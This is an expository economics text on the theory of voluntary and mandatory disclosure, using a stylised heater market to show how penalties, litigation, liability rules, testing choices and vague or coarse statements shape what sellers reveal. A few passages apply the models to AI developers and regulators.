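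Deterrence is easiest to see when the penalty goes to the state. Suppose, as before, that three quarters of sellers have evidence of their quality, and that without penalties, those with quality below 33 stay silent. If withholding evidence brings an expected fine of 10 regardless of quality, a seller with evidence discloses it unless silence would bring a price more than 10 above its true quality, so the threshold falls to 24. For every seller with evidence to disclose, the expected fine must reach 50, because buyers would then assume that any silent seller had no evidence and pay the average quality, 50. If the authority catches one withholder in ten, the fine must be 500, five times the value of the best heater.

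### Lawsuits that bring out the worst news

Penalties for silence rarely apply so evenly. Often someone has to sue, and a lawsuit is worthwhile only if the loss is large. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2023), in *Economic effects of litigation risk on corporate disclosure and innovation*, describe a 1997 model by Trueman in which a lawyer can sue when bad news comes out after the sale. The lawyer bears all the costs and keeps all the proceeds, so buyers gain nothing and there is no insurance effect. In the model, firms disclose good news and very bad news, and withhold anything in between.

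Suppose lawyers sue only if buyers overpaid by at least 20, and sellers find the consequences of losing too severe to risk. A seller then withholds a result only if its quality is less than 20 below the price of silence, *x*. Of every 100 sellers, 25 are untested, with heaters worth 50 on average, and 15 withhold a result, with heaters worth 10 less than the price on average. Buyers break even if their gain on the untested heaters equals their loss on the others:

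25 × (50 − *x*) = 15 × 10, which gives *x* = 44.

Tested sellers between 24 and 44 stay silent, and the other tested sellers disclose. The threat of a lawsuit makes those with the worst heaters disclose, but it also silences those between 33 and 44, who would disclose if there were no penalty. Buyers think better of a silent seller's heater than they would without the penalty, because they know that tested sellers with the worst heaters now disclose.

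### Compensation that raises the price of silence

Damages usually depend on how much the buyer overpaid. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) shows that such damages may not deter withholding at all. Suppose buyers pay 39 for a heater when the seller discloses nothing, and a seller has proof that its heater is worth 29. Staying silent brings in an extra 10. If an investigator discovers half of all withheld results and those sellers repay the whole overpayment, the expected damages are 5, so the seller still expects to gain 5 by staying silent.

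More generally, let *λ* be the share of the overpayment that buyers expect to recover, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. A seller of quality *t* gains (*x* − *t*)(1 − *λ*) from silence. As long as *λ* is below one, this gain is positive for every seller worth less than *x*, as it would be without damages. Damages shrink the gain but don't eliminate it, so they affect disclosure only through the price that buyers pay.

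The seller's choice is therefore the same if an insurer pays the damages, for a premium that the seller pays before it knows its quality. Suppose an insurer does so. Sellers who withhold results have heaters worth *x*/2 on average, so buyers overpay by *x*/2 and recover *λx*/2. To a buyer, such a heater is worth (1 + *λ*)*x*/2, including the expected compensation. With a share *p* of sellers tested, the price of silence satisfies

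*x* = [50(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 + *λ*)*x*²/200] / [(1 − *p*) + *px*/100].

Multiplying out gives

*p*(1 − *λ*)*x*² + 200(1 − *p*)*x* − 10,000(1 − *p*) = 0.

With *λ* at zero, this is the equation for Dye's original model, and *p* = 0.75 gives the familiar threshold of 33. If buyers expect to recover half their loss, the equation becomes 0.375*x*² + 50*x* − 2,500 = 0, and the threshold rises to about 39. Of every 100 sellers, 29 withhold a result, up from 25. Buyers still break even on average, because they pay about 39 for heaters worth an average of between 33 and 34 and expect about 5 in compensation.

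The threshold reaches 43 if buyers recover three quarters of their loss and 50 if they recover all of it. Better detection has the same effect as higher damages, since both raise *λ*. A regulator who improved enforcement might see fewer disclosures and wrongly conclude that sellers had stopped taking the law seriously.

The result reverses abruptly once expected damages exceed the buyer's overpayment. Hiding a bad test result then costs a seller more than it brings in, so every tested seller discloses. This happens only if sellers pay the damages themselves, because damages paid by an insurer don't deter them from staying silent. Dye's assumption that *λ* is below one seems safe for US securities lawsuits, since he notes that investors in these suits usually recover far less than they lost.

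Less disclosure need not mean worse products. In the same paper, a seller who can invest in quality before the sale invests more when damages are higher, because a seller with a better heater is less likely to have something to hide. But the earlier *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) concludes that when a company's own shareholders pay the damages, any change that makes the company disclose less also makes it invest less.

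The earlier paper also analyzes how important information must be before the law penalizes withholding it. Raising this threshold can reduce or increase disclosure. If the law covers nearly everything, raising the threshold slightly lets companies hide some news safely, so they disclose less. If the threshold is already high, raising it further makes investors so suspicious of silence that companies disclose more.

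### When both effects operate

Schantl and Wagenhofer combine the two effects by letting buyers and their lawyer share the damages. An insurer pays these damages, but a seller who loses in court also suffers a fixed personal penalty, such as harm to a manager's career. This fits US practice fairly well. They cite a study which found that individual officers and directors paid nothing in 98 percent of the settlements it examined from 2006 to 2012.

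In the model, everyone learns the true quality after the sale. Buyers who overpaid a silent seller can then go to a lawyer, who decides whether to sue, and the court always discovers whether the seller had evidence. Suppose again that three quarters of sellers are tested. A lawsuit costs the lawyer 6, the lawyer keeps 40 percent of the damages, and a seller who loses suffers a penalty of 30. In equilibrium, buyers then pay a silent seller about 40.

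The lawyer has to estimate the chance that a silent seller had evidence. If tested sellers of that quality would have kept quiet, that chance is still 75 percent, because tested and untested sellers are equally silent. The lawyer's expected fee is then 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.3, of the overpayment, which covers the cost of 6 only if buyers overpaid by at least 20. So only sellers whose heaters are worth less than 20 risk being sued.

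A tested seller of quality 30 can safely withhold its result and gain 10. A seller of quality 15 would gain 25 from silence but suffer a penalty of 30, so it discloses. A seller of quality 5 would gain 35, more than the penalty, so it withholds its result and accepts the lawsuit.

If a silent seller's heater turns out to be worth 15, the lawyer can infer that the seller hadn't tested it, because a seller who had would have disclosed its value. A lawsuit would fail, so the lawyer doesn't bring one. The threat of a lawsuit makes sellers disclose when they know their heater is worth between 10 and 20, even though the lawyer never sues over heaters in that range. The lawyer sues only when a silent seller's heater turns out to be worth less than 10.

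The price of 40 is consistent with this behavior. Of every 100 sellers, 25 have untested heaters worth 50 on average. Another 15 withhold results between 20 and 40, averaging 30. About 7 withhold results below 10, averaging 5, but buyers expect to recover 60 percent of a loss of 35, so these heaters are worth 26 to them. Across all three groups, the average value to buyers is about 40.

The table shows how the outcome depends on the personal penalty when everything else stays the same.

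| Personal penalty | Tested sellers who stay silent | Silent sellers whom the lawyer sues | Share of tested sellers who disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lawsuits possible | below 33 | none | 67% |
| 10 | below 38 | below 18 | 62% |
| 30 | below 10, and 20 to 40 | below 10 | 70% |
| 50 | 24 to 44 | none | 80% |

With a penalty of 10, lawsuits deter nobody from staying silent and the outcome resembles that of Dye's 2017 model, while with a penalty of 50 they deter everyone a lawyer would sue, as in Trueman's model. The two effects operate together only at penalties between these levels.

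In this example, the insurance effect only partly explains why sellers just below the upper threshold stay silent, although Schantl and Wagenhofer attribute their silence to it. If buyers received no compensation, a penalty of 30 would still raise the upper threshold from 33 to 37, because fewer sellers of very bad heaters would stay silent. Compensating buyers raises it further, to 40. Paying the damages to the state instead of the buyers would therefore reduce this kind of silence but not eliminate it.

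Making lawsuits more expensive for lawyers weakens both effects. Schantl and Wagenhofer find that this reduces disclosure if the personal penalty is large and increases it if the penalty is small. For intermediate penalties, the direction depends on how likely sellers are to have evidence. In one of their examples, the penalty is 20 and buyers keep 80 percent of the damages. If 80 percent of sellers have evidence, disclosure falls steadily as lawsuits become more expensive. If 90 percent have evidence, disclosure falls until a lawsuit costs the lawyer about 3 and then rises.

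Of the studies of US legal changes that Schantl and Wagenhofer review, two find that a greater risk of shareholder lawsuits reduces disclosure and three find the opposite. Their model could explain the disagreement. It predicts that a greater risk leads firms to disclose very bad news more often and mildly bad news less often, but few studies separate the two.

### Silence that lasts

A company that stays silent now can still disclose later, and investors notice how long it has been silent. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) study a manager who continuously observes whether a company's assets are sound. Proving good news costs money, while disclosing bad news is free. If the manager hides bad news, outsiders may discover it and the manager may have to pay a penalty.

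Without a penalty for withholding bad news, the share price falls during silence because the assets may have failed without anyone knowing. Eventually it falls so low that a manager with sound assets pays to prove it. With a large enough penalty, investors expect managers to release bad news some of the time, so silence becomes a favorable sign. Managers with good news no longer need to pay for proof, so they disclose it less often or not at all.

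In this equilibrium, managers must disclose bad news at random. If investors were sure that a manager with bad news would announce it today, the share price would jump as soon as the day passed without an announcement, so the manager would rather stay silent and benefit from the higher price.

Suppose sound assets are worth 100, failed assets are worth nothing, and failure is permanent. The manager's yearly pay equals the share price. Outsiders discover a hidden failure once every two years on average, and discovery costs the manager 80. Hiding a failure therefore costs 40 a year in expected penalties, so the manager starts to consider disclosure when the price has fallen to 40. If sound assets also fail once every two years on average, a manager hiding a failure discloses it at a rate of one third per year, which keeps the price at 40 while the silence continues. If failed assets can recover,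 the manager waits even longer, in the hope that the asset will recover before disclosure.

A large penalty can even benefit managers, because it lets them convey good news by saying nothing. But Marinovic and Varas also find that when detection depends on whistle-blowers who investigate for a reward, some concealment remains no matter how large the penalty is, because whistle-blowers, like buyers who must pay for their own checks, would stop investigating if no company hid anything.

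A different mechanism can make higher damages increase disclosure. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) models a company between two mandatory reports, whose managers receive private news at random times. The managers can be sparing, disclosing only news above a cutoff, or candid, disclosing everything. While they are sparing, the company's market value falls steadily during silence because investors increasingly suspect hidden bad news. The value stays constant during silence if the managers are being candid, since they would have disclosed any news they had.

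If the next mandatory report shows a value below what investors expected after the silence, the company pays them a share of the difference, whether or not the court discovers what the managers knew. As in Dye's 2017 model, higher damages raise the cutoff during sparing periods, so managers withhold more. But a longer sparing period also increases expected damages, so managers who start out sparing switch to candor sooner.

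Gietzmann and Ostaszewski compare the disclosure lost through the higher cutoff with the disclosure gained through earlier candor. At low damages the loss is usually larger, which extends Dye's result to their setting. Above a certain level of damages the gain is larger, and at still higher levels managers are candid throughout. They use the term "legal consistency zone" for the range in which higher damages increase disclosure.

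The zone depends on how the company pays its managers. Their contract rewards candor but penalizes too much of it, and where the zone begins depends partly on how strong that penalty is. Under some contracts, raising damages increases disclosure whatever the initial level of damages. The comparison of gains and losses also relies on numerical calculation. The model is therefore more useful as evidence that Dye's result can fail than as a guide to setting damages.

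### What the US rule on pure omissions changes

In *Macquarie v. Moab*, investors sued a fuel storage company that had not mentioned a coming cap on sulfur. They relied partly on Item 303, a regulation that requires companies to report known trends likely to affect their revenue or income. An appeals court held that breaking this requirement was enough to support a fraud lawsuit, but the Supreme Court disagreed in 2024. The main fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids leaving out a fact that is necessary to keep "statements made" from misleading, so an investor must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. A pure omission, which the Court defined as saying nothing when the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning, is not enough.

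The investors and the US government had argued that no such statement was necessary, because reasonable investors know that companies must report these trends. Their reasoning is close to that in Marinovic and Varas's model, where investors who expect bad news to come out treat silence as good news. The Court answered that the argument would remove the words "statements made" from the rule. The economic models support the investors' factual claim, if not their legal one, because in all of them silence changes what investors believe. Hardly any silence would then be a pure omission in the Court's sense.

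The ruling matters for the models because Schantl and Wagenhofer, and Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, treat Rule 10b-5 as the basis for lawsuits over withheld news. If lawsuits over pure silence disappear and nothing replaces them, the models make different predictions:

- In Dye's 2017 model, buyers stop expecting compensation, the threshold falls from 39 back to 33, and disclosure increases.
- In Trueman's model, the worst sellers no longer fear a lawsuit. In the example above, those below 24 go silent and those between 33 and 44 start to disclose, so the share of tested sellers who disclose falls from 80 to 67 percent.
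- In Schantl and Wagenhofer's model, disclosure rises from 62 to 67 percent if the personal penalty was 10, and falls from 70 to 67 percent if it was 30.
- In Marinovic and Varas's model, silence stops being good news. Managers hide bad news and go back to paying for proof of good news.
- In Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's model, managers stay sparing for longer. Disclosure falls if damages were high enough to be in their zone, and otherwise tends to rise.

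The securities regulator can still act, however, and a fine that doesn't go to investors deters withholding without insuring them against it. If the regulator actively pursues silence, the ruling may weaken the insurance effect more than the deterrence effect, and disclosure could increase. Companies with very bad news gain the most from the ruling where the regulator rarely pursues silence.

The ruling also gives a company with a mixed record a legal reason to avoid the subject altogether if it doesn't want to reveal all of it, because publishing only the favorable results may be a half-truth. In the models above, sellers and managers either disclose a piece of news in full or withhold it, so the models don't capture this choice.

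## When liability makes it safer not to test

The models so far treat the share of sellers who have evidence as fixed. In practice, sellers often decide whether to test their product. A penalty for withholding bad news applies only to sellers who have bad news, so a seller can also avoid it by never running the test.

### Why freedom to stay silent encourages testing

In 1985 Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analyzed a seller that can test its product at no cost. *Covert learning and disclosure* describes their model as one in which the seller chooses either to learn the quality exactly, with proof, or to learn nothing, in which case it can't prove that it doesn't know the quality.

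Suppose buyers believe that no heater seller has tested, so they pay 50 when a seller is silent. A seller who secretly tests can disclose any result above 50 and hide the rest. Half the time the seller discloses and gets 75 on average, and otherwise it gets 50, for an overall average of 62.5. Every seller therefore wants to test. Once buyers realize this, they stop attributing silence to ignorance, and unraveling leads sellers to disclose every result.

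Now suppose the law makes sellers publish any test result they have. A silent seller must then be untested, so buyers pay it 50. A seller that tests also gets 50 on average, because it can no longer hide bad results. If testing costs anything, or the seller is even slightly averse to risk, it will choose not to test, so a rule meant to inform buyers can leave them with no test results at all.

More testing isn't always better, however. In 1994, Steven Shavell studied the social value of information acquired before a sale. In the two-type version that Georgiadis presents, a seller free to stay silent values a test at the probability that the product is good times the difference between the price of a proven good product and the price after silence. That value is the same whether or not anyone can use the information. If a test costs 10 in the heater market, every seller still tests, and sellers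 keep 40 on average instead of 50. The 10 is wasted unless the results change something besides the price buyers pay, such as whether a buyer installs the heater.

### How the ranking depends on the liability rule

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives buyers such a decision. Each firm sells a different product, can pay to learn how much harm the product will cause on average, and sets its own price. Buyers value the product differently, and a buyer should go without it if its average harm plus its production cost exceeds its value to them.

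Suppose buyers value a heater at anywhere from 0 to 100, before allowing for harm, and the heater costs nothing to make. The expected harm is equally likely to be 0 or 60. The firm earns 25 per potential buyer if buyers know the heater is harmless, 4 if they know it is harmful, and 12.25 if nobody knows. A firm that must disclose its results earns 14.5 on average after testing, which is 2.25 more than it earns without a test. If the firm may stay silent and buyers believe it hasn't tested, a test is worth about 6.4. The table shows the total gain to the firm and its buyers, per potential buyer, after the cost of any test.

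| Cost of a test | Firm must disclose results | Firm may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | tests, 19.8 | tests, 19.8 |
| 3 | does not test, 18.4 | tests, 18.8 |
| 5 | does not test, 18.4 | tests, 16.8 |

Voluntary disclosure is better when a test costs 3, because it leads the firm to run a worthwhile test. When the test costs 5, the firm still runs it, even though the information is worth less than that.

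The example favors voluntary disclosure because every firm has the same testing cost, so buyers can infer that a silent firm's heater is harmful. Polinsky and Shavell let the cost vary, so some silent firms haven't tested. Buyers then overrate the firms that are hiding bad news and underrate the untested ones, as in Dye's model. The overall ranking can go either way, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines it.

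These results assume that firms do not pay for the harm. They also hold under a negligence rule, in which a firm pays only if it took too little care in making the product. Firms take the required care to avoid liability, so buyers still bear the losses and want to know the risk.

Under strict liability, the firm compensates buyers for all harm, so buyers don't need to know the risk and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. The firm still wants to know its own costs, but in the example a test is again worth only 2.25 to it, so it doesn't run the worthwhile test that costs 3. If buyers can reduce the harm by taking precautions, and careless buyers lose their compensation, the firm also has a reason to disclose bad news.

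The advantage of voluntary disclosure also depends on buyers not seeing who has tested. If they could, a seller who skipped the test would get the average price, while one who ran it would have to reveal the result, so testing would bring no more than it does under a mandate. In *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains*, Wong, Yang and Zhukov (2024) similarly find that when a firm doesn't know its supplier's social and environmental impacts, the market learns most if the firm can investigate unobserved and disclose voluntarily. Hidden testing also sometimes benefited both sides in Herresthal's model of product safety.

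Tim Friehe and Elisabeth Schulte (2026) examine the roles of observable testing, product liability and correlation between the risks of different products. Correlation matters because buyers may then learn something about a firm's rivals from its test result, which Polinsky and Shavell's model excludes. Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) cites their work in a model of AI laboratories that warn of dangerous capabilities. If a mandate changes which internal evaluations companies run, differences between mandatory and voluntary reports reflect changes in testing as well as in candor.

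### The penalty at which testing stops

Suppose a heater is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe one is worth 100 and a dangerous one is worth nothing. A test costs 4 and gives a clear answer 80 percent of the time. Buyers can't see whether a seller has tested. A seller who knows the heater is dangerous and says nothing faces an expected penalty of *L*, paid to the state.

If buyers believe that nobody tests, they pay 50 after silence. With probability 0.4, a test proves the heater safe and the seller gains 50. With probability 0.4, it shows that the heater is dangerous, and a seller who hides this still gets 50 but expects to pay *L*. The seller therefore tests if

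0.4 × 50 − 0.4 × *L* > 4, which means *L* < 40.

Above an expected penalty of 40, a seller whom buyers believe to be untested prefers to remain so.

Sellers may still test at an expected penalty *L* of up to 45 if buyers expect them to. Buyers then pay less when a seller is silent, so proving a heater safe raises its price by more. At these penalties, sellers with bad results disclose just enough of them to keep the price after silence equal to *L*. A test is then worth 0.8 × (50 − *L*), which falls to 4 when *L* is 45.

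| Expected penalty for hiding a known danger | Do sellers test? | Bad results that sellers disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | none |
| 20 | yes | 25% |
| 30 | yes | 67% |
| 39 | yes | 86% |
| 40 to 45 | depends on what buyers expect | |
| over 45 | no | no results exist |

Sellers would disclose every bad result only if the expected penalty were at least 50, as in the earlier example with a fixed share of informed sellers, but at that level no seller would test. Buyers learn the most when the penalty is just under 40, even though some sellers then hide a danger they know about.

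The limit changes with the chance of bad news, *b*. If buyers believe that nobody tests, the seller stops testing once the expected penalty exceeds

100(1 − *b*) − 4/(0.8*b*).

When only 5 percent of heaters are dangerous, the seller won't test even without a penalty, because proof of safety would raise the price only from 95 to 100.

In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) show that this conflict between honest reporting and testing arises more generally. In their model, an agency looks for dangerous products and fines a firm that knew of the danger. Economists usually advise combining rare inspections with the largest possible fine, which requires fewer inspectors. They show that a smaller fine can be better, even though it requires more inspections, when the same policy covers several markets and a severe policy would end testing in one of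 them.

In their model, a firm will test and report honestly only if the market rewards certainty, so that a product with an even chance of being safe earns less than half as much as one proven safe. In the penalty example, such a heater earns exactly half as much, which is why complete honesty ends testing there. Drug markets may be more favorable to testing and honest reporting, because a few drugs earn much of the value. Dahm and colleagues cite a study in which the most successful tenth of new drugs produced 52 percent of the total value.

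More frequent inspections before the sale can make it more profitable for a firm to hide bad news from the agency and buyers, because buyers think better of a silent firm when the agency finds nothing. Under some conditions, the fine must therefore rise with the frequency of inspections to keep the firm honest.

In the models, penalties can discourage testing, but the models do not measure how often this happens. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, studied a 2019 decision by the US drug regulator to end a reporting exemption for some medical devices and release 6 million withheld reports of adverse events. Innovation in the affected markets fell by 17 percent, mostly because firms learned about competitors' products, not because they lost their own ability to withhold information. The study is evidence that forced disclosure can change what firms invest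 in, but it did not measure testing.

### Making ignorance expensive

Polinsky and Shavell note that if a regulator could control testing perfectly, it should require disclosure as well. Real testing duties are narrower. US bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke. A firm can meet such a duty and still know nothing about the risks it doesn't cover. The regulator also doesn't know what a test costs each firm, so a broad duty will require some tests that aren't worth running.

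Another remedy is liability for what the seller should have known. Suppose the expected penalty in the example is 60. If it applies only to known dangers, nobody tests. Now suppose it also applies to a seller of a dangerous heater who stayed silent without testing, but not to one whose test was inconclusive. A seller who skips the test now faces an expected penalty of 30, because half the heaters are dangerous, so every seller pays 4 for the test. Sellers also disclose all bad results, because staying silent would bring a price of 50 but an expected penalty of 60.

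This remedy works because ignorance no longer protects sellers, but a court must decide which tests a careful seller would have run. It decides this after the danger has come to light, when the right test may look more obvious than it did before. The rule can also cause too much testing. In the example, sellers would pay up to 30 for the test even if nobody could use the results. California's AI law has a limited version of this remedy. Its good-faith exemption doesn't protect a developer whose false statement was unreasonable, but this applies only to developers who make a statement.

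Prior substantiation, the requirement to hold evidence before making a claim, also applies only to statements. US consumer-protection law has such a rule for advertising. In 2013, Kenneth Corts examined bans on false and unsubstantiated claims as ways to make firms acquire and reveal information.

Suppose claiming that a heater is safe raises its price by 30, the claim has a 10 percent chance of being false, and a conclusive test costs 4. A seller who tests first and makes the claim only if the heater passes gains an average of 0.9 × 30 − 4, or 23. If the law penalizes only false claims, a seller who skips the test gains 30 minus a tenth of the expected penalty for a false claim. That penalty must exceed 70 to make testing more profitable, although 30 is enough to deter a seller who knows the claim is false. If the law also penalizes every untested claim, an expected penalty of just over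 7 for the missing test is enough. A missing test may also be easier to detect than a false claim, because the authority can ask for the test report before anyone is hurt.

The disadvantage appears when tests are expensive. If a test costs 28, the seller would rather say nothing than test, and buyers lose a claim that was 90 percent likely to be true. Dahm and colleagues describe a related result from Corts (2014), who found that when information is costly, society may prefer some speculative claims that turn out false, so penalties for false advertising should not be severe enough to eliminate them.

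### Choosing how much to learn

A seller can also run a test that only partly reveals quality. Suppose a regulator approves heaters with an expected quality of at least 70. If the test measures quality exactly, the regulator approves 30 percent of heaters. With a pass/fail test and a pass mark of 40, it approves 60 percent, because the heaters that pass have an average quality of 70.

Shishkin (2022), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, studies this choice when a test produces evidence only some of the time, the sender can pretend it produced none, and only the receiver knows its standard for approval. If the test often produces no evidence, the sender chooses a pass/fail test. Detail about bad results is useless to the sender, who will hide them anyway, and grouping good results with excellent ones helps the sender. If the test produces evidence more often, the sender groups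 the worst results together and the best results together, but measures those in between exactly.

The pass mark rises as the test becomes more reliable if the receiver always sees which test the sender chose, but it falls if the receiver sees this only when the sender discloses a result. Greater reliability then makes silence more suspicious, so the sender accepts a weaker pass to avoid staying silent.

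The sender in Shishkin's model faces no liability, but a penalty for hiding known dangers would seem to make coarse tests more attractive. A seller whose heater fails a test with a cutoff of 40 doesn't know whether the heater's quality is 35 or 5, so the seller may be able to say truthfully that it never knew of a serious danger.

In *Covert learning and disclosure*, the sender can learn as much as it likes for free, without the receiver seeing what it looked for. If the sender can prove any news better than the receiver's initial belief, the receiver ends up knowing everything the sender knows, so the sender can influence the receiver only by choosing what not to learn. If it can't prove any such news, the sender's best equilibrium is one in which it learns nothing.

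Suppose half of AI models are safe and a regulator approves any model that it thinks is at least 70 percent likely to be safe. A developer that can prove any level of confidence will choose a test that passes all safe models and about 43 percent of dangerous ones. A pass makes the regulator exactly 70 percent confident that a model is safe, so it approves about 71 percent of models. If the regulator can verify only conclusive proof of safety, the developer has to find out for certain which models are safe to win any approvals, and the regulator approves only the safe half. *Covert learning and disclosure* finds that this arrangement is best for the receiver, here the regulator, but the result requires that conclusive proof exist and that the developer can look for it at no cost.

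## Vague statements: what they hide and from whom

A seller that runs an exact test can still report the result inexactly. If its heater scored 60, the seller can truthfully claim a score of "at least 40". This is strategic imprecision, in which the seller withholds part of what it knows because doing so is profitable.

### What counts as vague

In these models, a vague statement is a true claim that leaves more than one type possible, while a lie rules out the true type. If the scale ends at 100, "at least 40" leaves every type from 40 to 100 possible. Silence is the limiting case because it leaves every type on the scale possible.

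Economists do not all use "vague" this way. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) note in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* that some call a message vague when it contains random noise, and others when its words have no fixed meaning. A thermometer reading is noisy, for example, if it may be several degrees too high or too low. A buyer who later learns the quality can check whether "at least 40" was true, but a noisy reading may be wrong even if nobody misreported it. Glode, Opp and Zhang (2018) include this check in their definition of a verifiable message in *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions*, so the definition excludes noise.

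A hedged estimate reflects the limits of the seller's knowledge. "Between 50 and 70" is a hedged estimate if the test can't give a narrower range, and a vague statement if the seller knows the score was 60. The wording is the same in both cases, so a buyer can't tell which it is without knowing how precise the test was.

Ambiguity is different because readers can't agree on which types the words leave possible. The table applies these distinctions to a heater that scored 60.

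| Seller's statement | What it is |
|---|---|
| "It scored at least 40." | Vague |
| "It scored at least 70." | A lie |
| "It scored 60, but the test can be off by 10." | A hedged estimate, if the margin is genuine |
| "Low risk." | Ambiguous, unless a published scale defines "low" |
| "We found no significant concerns." | Ambiguous about what is significant and how hard the seller looked |

A seller who never ran a test could truthfully make the last statement too. Ambiguity also makes skepticism harder. A buyer can assume the worst about "at least 40" by paying 40, but "low risk" has no such floor, so the buyer has to guess the quality of the worst heater whose seller would risk using the phrase. The models below assume that everyone agrees on each statement's boundaries, so they apply better to ranges and defined grades than to adjectives.

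### Why a range fools only some buyers

Skeptical buyers make ranges unravel, as they did with "at least 50" in the classical model. Suppose a seller of quality 60 announces "between 40 and 100". A skeptical buyer assumes that the seller would have named a higher floor if it could, and pays 40. A naive buyer takes the midpoint and pays 70. If a share *n* of buyers are naive, the seller gets on average

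70*n* + 40(1 − *n*) = 40 + 30*n*.

A seller who proves the exact score receives 60. Stating the range earns more only if 40 + 30*n* > 60, so more than two thirds of buyers must be naive.

This calculation takes the skeptics' price of 40 as given, which makes sense when sellers can choose any true range. If standard wording left them only this range or an exact figure, sellers from 40 up to some quality *T* would use the range, and rational buyers would pay the average of that group. The seller at *T* is indifferent if

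*T* = 70*n* + (1 − *n*)(40 + *T*)/2, which gives *T* = (40 + 100*n*)/(1 + *n*).

The seller of quality 60 would then start to prefer the range once half the buyers were naive.

If the same seller can choose any range, it can do better by saying "between 60 and 100". Skeptical buyers pay 60 and naive ones pay 80, for an average of 60 + 20*n*. This beats exact disclosure even if only a few buyers are naive, and it beats a floor of 40 with both kinds of buyer. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) uses a model by Hagenbach and Koessler in which every sender does this, giving its true quality as the floor and the top of the scale as the ceiling. The range hides nothing from skeptical buyers, who can read the exact quality from the floor. Naive buyers overpay by half the distance from the floor to the top, which helps the worst sellers most. A naive buyer pays 60 to a seller of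 quality 20, which is 40 too much, and 95 to a seller of quality 90, which is 5 too much.

A rule that sellers must give an exact figure or say nothing protects naive buyers from ranges, but it also leads more sellers to stay silent. If half the buyers are naive, sellers below 33 say nothing under this rule. The average squared error falls from 833 to about 401 for naive buyers and rises from zero to about 31 for skeptical ones. Across all buyers, it falls from 417 to 216. Deversi and colleagues prove that, on their six-point scale, the rule improves overall accuracy whatever the share of naive receivers.

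### When the buyer can only say yes or no

Vague statements can also survive when every buyer is rational. The classical argument holds only if the best sellers in a group gain by proving how good they are, but they gain nothing if the buyer can only choose whether to buy at a set price.

Suppose a heater sells for 75 whatever its seller proves about its quality, and a buyer wants it only if she expects its quality to be at least 75. With full disclosure, only the quarter of sellers above 75 make a sale. But if all sellers from 50 up say "at least 50", their average quality is 75, and the buyer is just willing to buy from any of them. A seller of quality 90 has no reason to say more, because it would make the same sale at the same price. Sellers below 50 can't make the claim. The example follows one in *Withholding Verifiable Information*.

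*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) gives two conditions for such an arrangement to be an equilibrium. Each seller must do at least as well as it would by proving its exact quality, and the buyer must be willing to follow the recommendation in the message. A cutoff of 40 fails because the sellers above it average only 70. A cutoff of 80 fails because a seller of quality 78 would prove its quality and make a sale. Any cutoff from 50 to 75 satisfies both conditions.

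Full disclosure is also an equilibrium. If the buyer reads "at least 50" as exactly 50 and refuses, every seller above 75 proves its quality. The buyer prefers this outcome because she buys a quarter of the time and gains 12.5 on average when she does, whereas with a cutoff of 50 she buys half the time and gains nothing on average. She interprets the vague message correctly, but she can't use it to avoid the heaters between 50 and 75. A regulator that can only approve or refuse an AI model faces the same problem.

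Unraveling can return when the receiver has finer choices. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) shows that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome if the sender can prove any true fact and always wants a higher response, and if the receiver has diminishing marginal utility. These conditions may hold for a buyer who can purchase any quantity but not for one who must buy whole units.

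When the buyer has three options, the seller's best grouping can combine low and high values while leaving out those in between. Suppose a buyer wants the heater alone if she expects at least 50, and a bundle with an add-on if she expects at least 75, and the heater alone earns the seller half as much as the bundle. In the seller's best equilibrium, sellers between about 25 and 31 send the same message as those above about 69. Together they average 75, so the buyer takes the bundle. Deversi and colleagues observe that real senders rarely disclose such disconnected ranges, perhaps because the gap would alert naive readers.

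Wu also shows how a vague proof can become more useful when the sender adds a claim that nobody can check. In one example, a degree proves that a job applicant is skilled but not whether the skill is in finance or accounting, which are equally likely. A firm gains 1 from a correct placement and loses 2 from a wrong one, so it would reject an applicant who showed only the degree. Every applicant values a finance job at 2 and an accounting job at 1. In equilibrium, the financial analysts ask for finance and the accountants ask for each job half the time. The firm hires everyone who shows a degree and asks for accounting, but only half of those who ask for finance. Both requests are then worth 1 on average, so accountants gain nothing by asking for finance.

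### When the other side sets the price

Disclosing only a range can also protect the informed party from a counterpart with bargaining power. In the earlier example of a monopolist and its customers, both sides gained when buyers proved only that their valuations fell within a range.

Glode and colleagues prove that the partial disclosure that is best for the buyer also lets every worthwhile trade happen, if she chooses her disclosure plan before learning her valuation. If she chooses afterwards, the same holds in every equilibrium that passes two standard tests of reasonable beliefs. Ali and colleagues, who don't apply such tests, find a much wider range of outcomes. Glode and colleagues suggest that these incentives may help explain why Moody's Analytics publishes ratings in steps when issuers pay for them, but gives subscribing investors continuous scores.

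### Coarse grades that bring in more sellers

Vagueness can even leave rational buyers better informed, if it persuades more sellers to take part. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) study a certifier that measures quality exactly and wants to inform the public as well as it can. Sellers must spend time and effort to apply, which has the same effect as Verrecchia's disclosure cost.

Suppose applying costs 40. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers above 80 apply. If it reports only whether a heater scored above 50, buyers pay 75 for a heater that passes and 25 for any other. The difference exceeds the cost, so every seller above 50 applies. An honors scheme attracts still more sellers by giving a plain pass to scores between 40 and 80 and publishing the exact score above that.

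| What the certifier reports | Sellers who apply | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 20% | 427 |
| Pass or fail at 50 | 50% | 208 |
| Pass from 40, exact score from 80 | 60% | 107 |

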